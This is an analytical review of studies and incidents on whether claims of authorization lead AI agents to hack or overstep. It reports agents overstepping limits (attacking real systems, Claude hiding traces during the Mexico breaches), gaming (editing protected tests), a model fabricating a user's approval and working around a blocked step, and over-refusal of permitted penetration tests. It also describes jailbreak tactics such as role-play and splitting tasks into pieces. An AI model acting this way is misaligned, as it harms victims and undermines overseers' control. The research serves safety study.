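| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |

The models rarely obstructed legitimate security work, but they complied with roughly one in ten to one in six of the malicious coding requests. No model was consistently the most cautious. Opus 5 refused the smallest share of malicious coding requests but the largest share of harmful computer tasks. The differences in coding refusals are also small. Different behavior on about four of the 61 requests could produce the 6.7-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

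Claude models show a tradeoff between refusing malicious requests and avoiding over-refusal. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, that model helped with the largest share of benign and dual-use security tasks among the models compared, but it also refused the smallest share of malicious requests. Anthropic found that the earlier Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

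These rates can't be compared directly with the benchmark's. Anthropic says Claude should help with website testing, whereas Jones and colleagues want agents to refuse it for critical infrastructure. An agent that readily accepts a scope might therefore score well on the dual-use requests and badly on the medium-level tasks. The malicious requests violate Anthropic's usage policy, so the test provides little evidence about requests that would be acceptable if the user really had permission.

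The company also ran these tests without the additional safeguards in its products, such as classifiers, which are separate models that screen conversations and can block them. An attacker using Fable 5.1 would have to get past both the model and the classifiers. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and accepts that they will block some harmless work.

None of these coding and computer-use results covers Claude Fable 5.2 or OpenAI's GPT-6 series. The closest OpenAI result described earlier is Yang and colleagues' GPT-5.5 result, because the GPT-6-Luna result concerned drug research.

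Staying within limits is a separate skill from refusing malicious requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 is much less likely than other recent models to act outside the boundaries it has been given, even though it refused the fewest malicious coding requests. This might help if an agent is given an honest scope, but a dishonest user can write a false one.

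The most relevant finding is from Anthropic's broader audit of simulated conversations and tasks, in which Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5. But Mythos 5.1 refused more of the malicious coding requests, 90.3% compared with 83.6%. These differences are modest and come from different tests, but they suggest that a model can get better at refusing plainly malicious work without becoming harder to persuade with a claim of authorization.

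## Four hundred penetration tests described as authorized

*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) measured how consistently agents behave by giving four models the same hacking task 100 times each. The prompt described the work as an authorized security assessment, and no model refused in any of the 400 runs. Erdem did no runs without the authorization wording, so the result can't show whether the wording made a difference.

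### The server and the control loop

Erdem set up a cloud server with three deliberately weak services. The first was Juice Shop, a fake online store made for security training, with a search box that gave attackers access to its database. The second was a remote login with a guessable password, and the third was a file server that let anyone download a list of credentials. Each model received the server's IP address and instructions that named the tools to use and the stages of the attack. The scaffold ran the model's commands one at a time and returned the output, for up to 25 turns.

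If a model refused in either of the first two turns, the scaffold restated that the work was authorized. A later refusal ended the run. The table shows how many runs out of 100 had each outcome.

| Model | Refused at any point | Exploited at least one service | Exploited all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 92 | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 69 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 100 | 56 |
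| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0 | 79 | 25 |

All four models complied every time if compliance means not refusing, but they completed the attack in only 25% to 85% of runs, depending on the model. Attacks failed because Qwen often declared the job finished too early, GPT-4o-mini sometimes ran out of turns, and server errors cut 39 of Claude's runs short. None of the four was its developer's strongest model when Erdem ran the tests in March 2026, so the result is weak evidence about the most capable agents.

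### Whether any model refused at first

Erdem's main finding is that no model still refused after the authorization was restated. But no model had refused before the restatement either, since Erdem's separate category for runs in which a model refused and then recovered is empty for all four models. The study therefore doesn't show whether repeating a claim of authorization can persuade a model to drop a refusal.

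The scaffold could have missed refusals. To detect them, it relied on signals from the model's provider or on a label the model wrote itself, and the instructions did not list "refused" among the permitted labels. A refusal in ordinary prose would have counted as "unknown". However, Erdem reports examining every response, and a search of Claude's logs for common refusal phrases found none.

A harder problem is that the software deleted and repeated any run in which every turn was "unknown". Erdem intended this to remove runs with a failed connection, but it could also have removed runs in which a model refused in prose from start to finish. If a model had done that in 30% of its attempts, the 100 runs that Erdem kept would still contain almost no refusals. The deleted logs, if copies exist, would show whether this happened.

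### The 42% that were server errors

In an earlier draft, Erdem reported that Claude refused in 42% of runs. The scaffold had recorded 91 of 1,135 calls to Claude as refusals, and these occurred in 42 of the 100 runs. When Erdem audited the logs, all 91 contained the same error message from Anthropic's servers. According to Anthropic's documentation, this error means the service is temporarily overloaded. Anthropic's client software retries such calls twice by default, but Erdem's scaffold did not retry them.

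The mistake arose because the scaffold defined refusal differently across providers. It recorded a refusal for Google's and OpenAI's models when the provider signaled that it had blocked the content, but for Anthropic's models it counted almost any failed call as a refusal. Claude's failed calls were therefore the most likely to be miscounted as refusals, which made the draft's comparison between models unfair.

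An overloaded server will probably still be overloaded a few seconds later, so one error was likely to follow another. After one "refusal", the next turn was another "refusal" 88% of the time, which Erdem first interpreted as a trap that Claude could not get out of.

Several clues suggest that the servers caused the failures. The failed calls came back in about half a second, while real answers took two to five seconds. In one run, Claude had already carried out four turns of the attack when the fifth call failed. The problem also got worse overnight. Claude exploited the web store in 84% of its first 50 runs and 54% of its last 50, although the prompt had not changed.

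An error like this could reverse the conclusion of a study on authorization claims. Suppose Erdem had also run Claude without the authorization wording, on a day when the servers were working normally, and Claude had refused 10% of the time. Because of the false 42% figure, the wording would have seemed to raise refusals by 32 points, when it had actually eliminated them. Alternating between the two prompts would protect against this, because a server problem would then affect both.

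Control runs can also expose scoring errors. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) searched agents' replies for words showing that they had noticed an order to stop. A run with no such order also matched, because one of the words was part of an account name.

### What zero refusals in 100 runs means

A count of zero does not prove that the true rate is zero. If a model refuses each run with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no refusals in 100 runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

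(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If the true refusal rate were above 3%, at least one refusal would have appeared more than 95% of the time. The 3% comes from a common shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of trials. Erdem's interval for another count of 0 in 100 extends higher, to 3.7%, because it is two-sided and uses a different formula.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the shortcut to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from a series of operations without complications that a technique is safe. The upper limit tells them how high the complication rate could plausibly still be. Here it is the highest plausible refusal rate, and even that rate would stop few attackers. An attacker who was refused could try again, and at a refusal rate of 3%, two refusals in a row would happen about once in 1,100 attempts.

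The bound for Claude should be somewhat higher, because 31 of its runs ended before it had exploited anything, nearly all because of server errors. Counting only the other 69 runs raises the bound to 4.2%. Pooling all 400 runs lowers it to about 0.75%, but that figure applies to the average refusal rate of the four models, so one model could still refuse 3% of the time if the others never did.

These bounds apply only to repeated use of one prompt against one server. Another prompt might fail every time, as the shorter of two prompts did with several models in Jones and colleagues' benchmark. Running 100 different briefs once each would reveal more about how agents respond to authorization claims in general than running one brief 100 times.

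### The missing control condition

Erdem interprets the result as support for a theory that a model's training to be helpful conflicts with its training to be safe, and that helpfulness prevails in a professional setting. The theory may be right, but the 400 runs can't test it because, as the paper acknowledges, they all used the professional setting. Since nobody measured compliance without the claim, the claim could have raised it by anywhere from 0 to 100 points.

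These models might have complied anyway. The opening message identified the target only by a numeric address, so nothing in it showed that the target was a site they might refuse to attack, such as a famous website or a hospital. Once they reached the server, they found a well-known training application and a login account named "honeypot", a term for a decoy system. An agent that noticed either could reasonably have concluded that the attack would harm nobody.

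Erdem owned the server, so the permission was also real. Complying was the right response, and in that sense the study found no over-refusal. An impostor could have sent the same prompt with the address of someone else's server, but the agent might then have found customer records or a company's name during the attack. Erdem's server contained no such signs of another owner, so the study can't show whether they would have made agents stop.

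A control prompt would have to describe the work neutrally, as finding and exploiting weaknesses in a server, because "penetration test" implies approval even without the word "authorized." It would also have to keep the same tools, stages and approximate length. A third version could say that the owner had not approved the work, a check that would also help with Jones and colleagues' briefs.

The experimenter would also have to change the scaffold. Currently, a refusal in the control runs would trigger the restatement, which would introduce the claim that the control is meant to leave out. The simplest solution is to score the model's first reply, before the scaffold responds. With 100 runs of each version, a difference of six refusals without the claim to none with it would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A full four-cell comparison would also require running both versions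 of the prompt in chat.

A small experiment with a harmless task suggests that such wording can matter. Munirathinam asked GPT-4o to check a server's free disk space despite a notice barring AI agents, and the model withdrew in all five trials. When the system prompt added that the owner had approved the check, it withdrew in only one of five.

Adding a control without the claim might not settle the question. *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026), which studies agents that manipulate other agents, includes cases with and without a clause that invokes authority. The agents made an unauthorized request in every case, so the clause could not have increased the rate. If Erdem's models attacked the server just as readily without the claim, the next step would be to test a task they sometimes refuse. On such a task, the claim could raise or lower refusals, since removing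 the authorization wording lowered them in *Defensive Refusal Bias*.

### Refusals in a real penetration test

Claude Sonnet 4 never refused Erdem's task, but it refused another that also had real permission. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, had ten professionals and several AI agents look for weaknesses in a large university's computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The university's IT staff knew about the test and monitored the network, and a member of the research team watched each agent and could stop it.

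Most of the agents received the same instructions to find and exploit weaknesses in a list of address ranges, within limits such as avoiding disruption. The instructions did not state that the university had approved the test, so the agents had to infer it. The table omits Incalmo, a scaffold that stalled early and found nothing.

| Scaffold | Model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4 | Refused |
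| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 findings, 57% valid |
| ARTEMIS | Claude Sonnet 4, with several models supervising | 11 findings, 82% valid |
| MAPTA | GPT-5 | Refused |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 5 findings, 80% valid |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 7 findings, 57% valid |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 11 findings, 55% valid |

In ARTEMIS, the researchers' own scaffold, a supervising model divides the work among sub-agents, and a separate module writes a system prompt for each one. Lin and colleagues conclude that scaffolding and prompting determined whether the models refused. The best support is the contrast between Claude Code and CyAgent, which ran the same model with the same instructions. The researchers attribute Claude Code's refusal to its specialization in software engineering, which is plausible, but they did not test this by changing its system prompt. The contrast for GPT-5 is weaker evidence because MAPTA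 accepted only the list of targets, so the model had less information about the job.

There were also few trials. Lin and colleagues don't say how many times Claude Code and MAPTA refused, and they ran ARTEMIS only twice, once in each configuration. By the calculation used for Erdem's runs, no refusals in two trials is compatible with a true refusal rate as high as 78%. That probably overstates the uncertainty, since each trial lasted 16 hours and involved many sub-agents, any of which could have refused.

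No scaffold ran both with and without a statement of approval, so this study can't isolate the effect of claiming authorization either. It does show that Erdem's zero for Claude Sonnet 4 doesn't hold in every setup. The university had permitted the test, so the two refusals were over-refusals. The researchers still got results from both models by switching scaffolds, and an impostor who met the same refusals could do the same.

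## Forged permission to edit protected tests

In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) ran the same task with and without a claim of permission, which neither Jones and colleagues nor Erdem did. Zhang tested three recent models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The agents had to repair software without changing a protected test, and some received a forged message saying they could change it. Agents edited the test in three of the 52 episodes with the forged message and in none of the 150 without it.

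### Tests that no honest repair can pass

The tasks come from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which adds contradictions to existing software tests. A test runs a program and checks the result. In these tasks, one line of a test might require a function to return 4 for some input, while a copy of that line requires 5. No correct repair can satisfy both, so an agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by editing the test. In the original experiment, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of such tasks in large software projects, despite an instruction to stop and report flawed tests. The rate fell to 9% when the model could end a task by flagging it for a human.

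Zhang used seven of these tasks, each with a real bug as well as the contradictory test. The system prompt told the agent not to modify the tests. The first user message explained the contradiction and said that altering the tests was an option, but outside the agent's scope. In the default condition, the message said nothing else. In two other conditions, it added that another agent had altered the test. In one, that agent had received no penalty, and in the other, the change had been reversed as a violation. In the forged-permission condition, the message claimed that a human in charge had approved the edit for this task.

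The default version is a proper control for the forged version. All the agents knew about the shortcut, so the two versions differ only in the claim of permission and the name of the supposed sender.

Zhang ran every condition in three setups. Two used a strict system prompt that explicitly put the tests out of scope, one with restricted tools and the other with open tools. With restricted tools, the agent could change a file only by writing a patch, an exact list of lines to remove and add. The open tools included a command line, Python and a text editor. The third setup used restricted tools and a prompt, adapted from the original benchmark, that told the agent to leave the tests alone and stop if they were flawed.

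### What the agents did

The table shows how many episodes with the forged permission included an edit to the test. The numbers in parentheses are for the other three conditions combined. An edit counts even if the agent later undid it.

| Model | Strict prompt, restricted tools | Strict prompt, open tools | Benchmark prompt, restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6 (0 of 19) | 0 of 7 (0 of 21) | 0 of 7 (0 of 21) |
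| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 7 (0 of 21) | 2 of 7 (0 of 18) | 0 of 4 (0 of 10) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 of 7 (0 of 19) | 0 of 2 (0 of 9) | 1 of 5 (0 of 12) |

Fable never edited a test. With the strict prompt, it escalated to a human in all 53 episodes, and it rejected the forged permission because of its source. With the benchmark prompt, it escalated in only 6 of 28 episodes, probably because that prompt told it to stop. Fable had 20 forged-permission episodes, so by the calculation used for Erdem's runs, its true rate of editing tests in such episodes could still be as high as 14%.

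Sol made both of its edits with open tools. In one of those episodes, it had fixed the real bug before it broke the rule, using the official repair it downloaded from the internet and confirming that it worked. Gemini deleted the contradictory lines once and restored them on its next turn, so checking only the final files would have missed that edit.

Agents made no edits in 104 episodes with reports of another agent breaking the rules. The strict prompt told agents not to treat such behavior as permission, which could explain much of that result. But agents also made no edits in the 30 episodes with the benchmark prompt, which had no such warning.

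The forged permission also made agents less likely to ask for help. With the strict prompt, Gemini escalated to a human in 22 of 28 episodes without the claim but in only one of nine with it, usually refusing outright instead. Sol's escalations fell from 10 of 39 episodes to none of 14. This drop is undesirable because a human could have checked the claim.

### How strong the evidence is

Sol's two edits could be due to chance. Suppose the claim had no effect and the edits fell at random among Sol's 25 episodes with open tools. The probability that both would land in the seven forged-permission episodes is

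C(7, 2) ÷ C(25, 2) = 21 ÷ 300 = 7%

where C(n, 2) is the number of ways to choose two episodes from n. This is above the usual 5% threshold, so the pattern is only suggestive. It also depends on combining the default condition with the two about other agents. Compared with the default condition alone, where Sol made no edits in five episodes, the probability rises to 32%. The claim effect is 29 percentage points, but a count of 2 in 7 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 4% to 71%.

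Gemini's edit strengthens the case somewhat. Of the 17 episodes with the benchmark prompt, five had forged permission, and the edit occurred in one of those five. This would happen by chance 29% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives about 2%, but this combines the results after seeing them and treats episodes as independent even though the same seven tasks recur. Zhang also reports one more edit on a set of five harder tasks and describes it as consistent with Sol's pattern, but gives no counts by condition.

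Missing episodes may also have affected the results. Seven tasks, four conditions, three setups and three models would make 252 episodes, but Zhang counts 202 as valid. Of the 50 missing episodes, three were from Fable, 17 from Sol and 30 from Gemini. At least some were excluded because of a problem reading replies that contained more than one action. If agents that are quicker to act are more likely to write such replies, the exclusions could have removed episodes in which an agent edited the protected tests.

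The count also leaves out cheating that doesn't involve editing the tests. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5 often passed impossible tests without editing them, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. The Claude models they tested cheated mainly by editing the tests. Counting only edits may therefore make OpenAI's models look more obedient than they are.

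No agent received real permission to edit the tests. Fable might have left them alone even if the system prompt had allowed changes, in which case its perfect record would partly reflect over-refusal. Moving the permission into the system prompt would test this.

### Whether easier tools made a difference

Sol edited the test in two of seven forged-permission episodes with open tools and in none of seven with restricted ones. If the tools made no difference, a split that uneven would occur 23% of the time. Zhang suggests that easier tools may make the model more likely to act on a claim it already takes seriously.

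The counts don't test that idea well. With open tools, Sol treated the edit as a real option in five episodes and made it in two of them. With restricted tools, it considered the edit in only one episode and decided against it, which is too little data to show how often it would have gone ahead. The larger change was in how often Sol considered the edit, so the model may just be more likely to think of an action when it is easy.

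The prompts differed too. The one for restricted tools stated that the patch tool made only permitted edits to the source code, so Sol may have assumed that it couldn't change the test. Open tools also gave the agent new abilities, such as internet access, so Zhang calls the result an association.

Removing agents' ability to edit tests is more reliable than making edits inconvenient. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only prevented direct changes and preserved most of the agents' legitimate performance, although some agents still cheated in other ways.

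### Judging harm and judging who may grant permission

In most of the experiments described so far, a model could refuse because the request looked harmful. Editing a test is routine programming work, and it was wrong here only because the system prompt forbade it and the message granting permission had no authority to override that ban. A model that reliably recognizes fraud or hacking could still get this wrong.

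Developers address this problem with separate training that teaches models an instruction hierarchy, in which system prompts outrank user messages and both outrank text the agent finds while working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports training the models to follow a deploying company's rules about when to ask for confirmation, in line with this hierarchy. It also reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

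The permission was more plausible than the word "forged" suggests. It came in a user message, and in ordinary work the user may own the code and be entitled to change the tests. The system prompt also didn't specify who could lift the ban. Sol's mistake was letting a user message override the higher-ranking system prompt, rather than failing to detect a lie.

Anthropic's audit scores models separately on resisting unverifiable claims of authorization and on respecting explicit limits set by a user or deploying company. Mythos 5.1, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, did worse than Opus 5 on the first score but better than all earlier released models on the second. Fable's record in Zhang's test is consistent with the second result, since the agents had an explicit rule to follow. The test provides little evidence about how Fable would treat a claim of permission for a harmful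 task that no such rule forbids.

Agents can also invent permission. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found that when a deletion required the user's explicit approval, Fable 5.1 in one case made up a quote from the user approving it. In another case, a subagent refused to post a code review because a message from another agent didn't count as the user's consent. Fable 5.1 then tried to start a new subagent with instructions written in the user's name, but a safeguard blocked the command. Such workarounds appeared in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses.

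Agents do better when they can look up who has permission. *SudoBench* contains 135 pairs of scenarios in which the same request is authorized in one version and unauthorized in the other. Without information about authorization, each of ten models handled both versions correctly in fewer than 16% of pairs. If the versions look identical, an agent that complies with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. With the information, the best results rose to 67% to 73%, though agents still often failed to use it correctly.

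*DeputyBench* (2026) isolates this skill further in 28 tasks. It keeps the request, the requester and the system prompt the same, and changes only the company's record of what is authorized and the resulting consequences. Another version hides the deciding evidence. Comparing the versions could show whether agents act on the record or on how the request sounds.

### Ordinary pressure and forged approvals

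Agents also exceed their authority when nobody is trying to deceive them. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 real cases of overstepping. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent oversteps if it posts there from the user's account. In every task, the agent is technically able to take the forbidden action but can finish without it.

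Agents overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, which covered four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three scaffolds. The overall rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%).

The potential for harm made little difference either. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs when the forbidden action would cause direct harm and in 20.8% when it wouldn't. The difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that recognizing harm isn't enough to keep agents within their authority, since the gap should otherwise have been much larger.

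Zhang and colleagues also compared ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or an inconvenient correct procedure, with malicious text placed where the agent would find it. Across 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% with malicious text (p = 0.002). GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 18.4% and 11.7%. All four models overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, although the difference was not statistically significant for GLM 5.3.

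The malicious text is of two kinds. False permissions are forged policies, approvals or signs of authority that make the agent seem to be allowed to do more than it is, while the other kind directly orders the forbidden action. The published 17.6% combines both kinds, so false permissions alone could have worked more or less often than that. False permissions also differ from authorization claims as defined here, because the agent could discover the forgery by checking where the document came from.

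Some of the ordinary pressures closely resemble a false permission. In one, a person without authority presents the forbidden action as reasonable or urgent. In another, an old instruction from the user, which the agent may find in stored memory, still seems to apply after circumstances have changed. The comparison therefore doesn't separate runs with a claim of permission from runs without one. It also has no version without pressure, so it can't measure the effect of a claim.

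Training may explain why malicious text was less effective than a colleague's casual suggestion, which looks less like an attack. Developers test their models heavily against instructions hidden in web pages and tool results. On one such test, OpenAI's robustness score rose from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.91 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. The simulated user always refused forbidden actions when asked, so asking in time could have prevented the mistake. But the agents that asked may have been more cautious to begin with, and in 68% of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, the agent first asked only after taking the forbidden action.

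## Real intrusions that used a security-testing pretext

Criminals have also made false claims of permission to agents, and in at least two cases the agents then broke into real organizations. One was an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and the other was a series of breaches of Mexican government bodies. In both, the attackers told Anthropic's Claude that the work was legitimate security testing. In a third group of incidents, Claude models attacked real systems after being given a false statement by people who believed it was true. The crimes had no control conditions, but they involved real victims, which few experiments can safely do.

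### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations, and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

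Human operators chose the targets. Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. Anthropic estimates from the volume and pace of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but doesn't explain how it calculated that share. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude often overstated its findings and reported passwords that didn't work.

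The attackers gave approval before Claude exploited a system, used stolen passwords to move further into a network or extracted data. Companies use similar checkpoints to keep agents within their authority. Here the checkpoints did not protect the victims, because the attackers were the ones approving each step.

The operators posed as legitimate security testers to get Claude to take part. In its full report, Anthropic writes that they claimed to work for cybersecurity firms, but in a blog post with the same title, it writes that they told Claude it was an employee of such a firm. The first version is a claim about the user, while the second gives the model a role, as Jones and colleagues' prompts did. Both imply that the targets' owners had agreed to a test.

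The operators also split each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking a password. Each looked legitimate by itself, and Claude carried them out without seeing the whole plan.

Anthropic calls the role-play the key to getting Claude's help, but it's unclear from this case how much it mattered, because the attackers also split the work into small tasks. Separating the two effects would require comparing sessions with neither tactic, the claim of security testing alone, the splitting alone, and both, and Anthropic describes only the last. Claude might have scanned a network without any claim, since administrators run such scans every day. The claim may have mattered only for steps that are hard to pass off as routine, such as extracting password records from a company's database. The tactics may also have reinforced each other, because the claim gives an innocent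 reason for a suspicious step, and the splitting hides the later steps that would contradict the claim. Anthropic could investigate this by rerunning Claude from points in the original sessions with the claim removed, a method it later used on its own evaluation incidents.

Independent researchers disputed the disclosure because it contained no indicators of compromise, according to Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026). Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other defenders can use to recognize an attack and check claims about it. Anthropic's original report says that it shared information with the authorities, industry partners and affected organizations, so some outsiders may have seen more than the public did. Without published traces, though, readers have to rely on Anthropic's account of who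 the attackers were and how much Claude did. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the blog post's figure for Claude's peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the story because it sells AI and recommends it for cyber defense. But it also admitted that attackers had tricked its own model, so it is unlikely to have invented the story outright. The doubts are more about how new and autonomous the campaign was than about whether the operators used a pretext.

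### The breaches in Mexico

The Mexican case has a fuller record because the attacker left the evidence exposed. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, found the evidence, including long conversations with Claude, while searching for signs of hacking online. According to Check Point Research, the recovered logs contain 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that the AI executed, or about five per prompt.

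The attacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a program that rewards people for reporting flaws in an organization's systems. Claude expressed suspicion from the start. When the attacker's rules included deleting logs and command history, Claude called this a red flag and replied, "In legitimate bug bounty, you don't need to hide your actions."

Claude could not check whether the bounty existed, but it could see that the instructions didn't fit one. Checking for such mismatches burdens honest users less than refusing every unverified claim, because honest testers seldom need to hide anything. But a liar can easily evade the check by leaving out the details that don't fit.

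The attacker then stopped debating with Claude and gave it detailed written instructions, and the attack went ahead. According to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarizes Gambit's technical report, the attacker could run code on a live government server about 40 minutes after Claude first refused. Claude later helped hide traces by altering timestamps on a compromised system, which Check Point lists among the steps Claude took without being asked.

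Accounts differ on what changed Claude's response. SC Media attributes it to the attacker posing as an authorized security researcher. SOCRadar reports that the claim of authorized work wasn't enough, so the attacker added the instructions. The second account fits the transcript better, because Claude objected after it had been told about the bounty. Still, the sequence doesn't isolate the effect of claiming authorization, because the attacker changed several things at once and, according to Anthropic, kept probing until something worked.

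Claude refused or resisted some requests throughout the campaign and asked for evidence of authorization, according to Eyal Sela of Gambit, quoted in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government and private citizen records*. By Gambit's count, it still generated and executed about 75% of the remote hacking activity. A model can therefore refuse some requests and still enable a large crime if the user can rephrase them or move on to the next step.

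The published accounts disagree on basic facts:

| | Earlier or differing account | Other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | From December 2025 for about a month (Claims Journal) | Late December 2025 to mid-February 2026, with preparation in November (SOCRadar) |
| Victims | Ten agencies and a financial institution (Security Affairs) | Nine government bodies (Check Point, SOCRadar, Live Science) |
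| Attackers | A small group (Live Science) | One operator (Check Point, SOCRadar) |

The dates may differ because of further analysis between Claims Journal's article in February and Gambit's technical report in April. The higher victim count comes from Security Affairs' *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*.

Some of the supposed victims deny that they were breached. The national electoral institute said it had found no breach or unauthorized access in recent months. The state of Jalisco denied a breach and said that only federal networks were affected, yet SOCRadar lists 50,000 patient records among the data stolen from the state. The federal tax authority had not commented when Claims Journal published, but SC Media reports that it also dismissed the claim. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026), an entry in a database of AI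 incidents, classes the case as actual harm despite the denials. The entry adds little evidence because its explanation is AI-generated and relies on the same research.

The misuse of Claude is better established than the size of the theft, because Anthropic, Claude's developer, investigated Gambit's findings, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. The figure of 195 million taxpayer records comes from Gambit, which published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

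OpenAI's role is also disputed. The company said its tools refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules. But Gambit found that the attacker used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to analyze data from 305 of the tax authority's servers, producing 2,597 reports. Both accounts could be true if the tools refused other requests, since summarizing a server's settings looks much less like an attack than breaking into it does.

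### A false premise without a liar

The third group of incidents comes from the security evaluations mentioned earlier, in which Anthropic wrongly told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. In these capture-the-flag exercises, the models had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of data, and the prompt set no limits on where they could look. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the exercises, knew that a configuration error had left the machines online. In seven runs, involving four models, Claude attacked outsiders' systems.

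Claude Mythos 5 treated the real internet as part of the exercise. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python programs, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's leaked credentials to enter its database. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run, by itself, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, only 1% of the model's actions were followed by written reasoning that clearly made the same judgment.

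Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the plan, adding signs that the network was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it continued in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs. It abandoned the plan only when a tool result stated outright that the host was on the public internet.

Claude Opus 4.7's fictional target had nearly the same name as a real company. After failing to break into the fictional target, the model attacked the real company, downloading users' data and deleting an account. Like several models in Jones and colleagues' benchmark, it recognized that the site was real and continued. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

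Anthropic reran parts of one Opus 4.7 transcript with different information added. The table shows how often the model then acted against the real company.

| Information added | Only read pages or data | Scanned, changed data or tried to bypass a login | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% | 23% |
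| A user message prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two conditions resemble the check proposed earlier for Jones and colleagues' briefs. The percentages are consistent with 48 runs per condition, so the 46-point drop after the notice has a 95% margin of error of about 18 points. Opus 4.7 evidently takes permission into account when somebody denies it. But all the runs start from one transcript, so they show little about other tasks. They also measure the effect of withdrawing a permission the model had assumed, whereas an attacker would falsely claim permission.

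Without such a reminder, Opus 4.7's reasoning raised ownership or authorization in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked the model whether it was authorized, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had given the authorization, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. Asking who gave permission before the first attack might therefore prevent some mistakes of this kind, though it would help less against a liar, who can make up an answer.

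Anthropic has changed its explanation of these incidents. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. Anthropic found it somewhat encouraging that the newest model involved, an internal research model, stopped once it realized that a target was real. By September, the company had rerun that model from the same point, and it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the configuration error.

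### What incident reports leave out

The incident with the internal research model shows that a single case can mislead. Anthropic could correct the first impression only because it had the transcript and could run the model again. Outsiders can't check the two crimes this way.

Attackers have falsely claimed to be testing security during real intrusions. These cases weaken one explanation for the laboratory results, that agents comply only because simulated tools and invented victims look fake. In the espionage campaign and in Mexico, Claude worked on live networks with real data, although the pretext may still have led it to expect no harm.

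The reports can't show how often such a pretext works. The number of published cases depends on three unknowns:

published cases = attempts × success rate × share of successes that become public

If one success in five becomes public, two published cases could come from 20 attempts with a 50% success rate or from 2,000 attempts with a 0.5% success rate. When the model refuses an attacker, there is no victim and usually no report. Such failed attempts are probably common, since Anthropic (2026) writes in its September threat report that determined attackers continuously test its safeguards.

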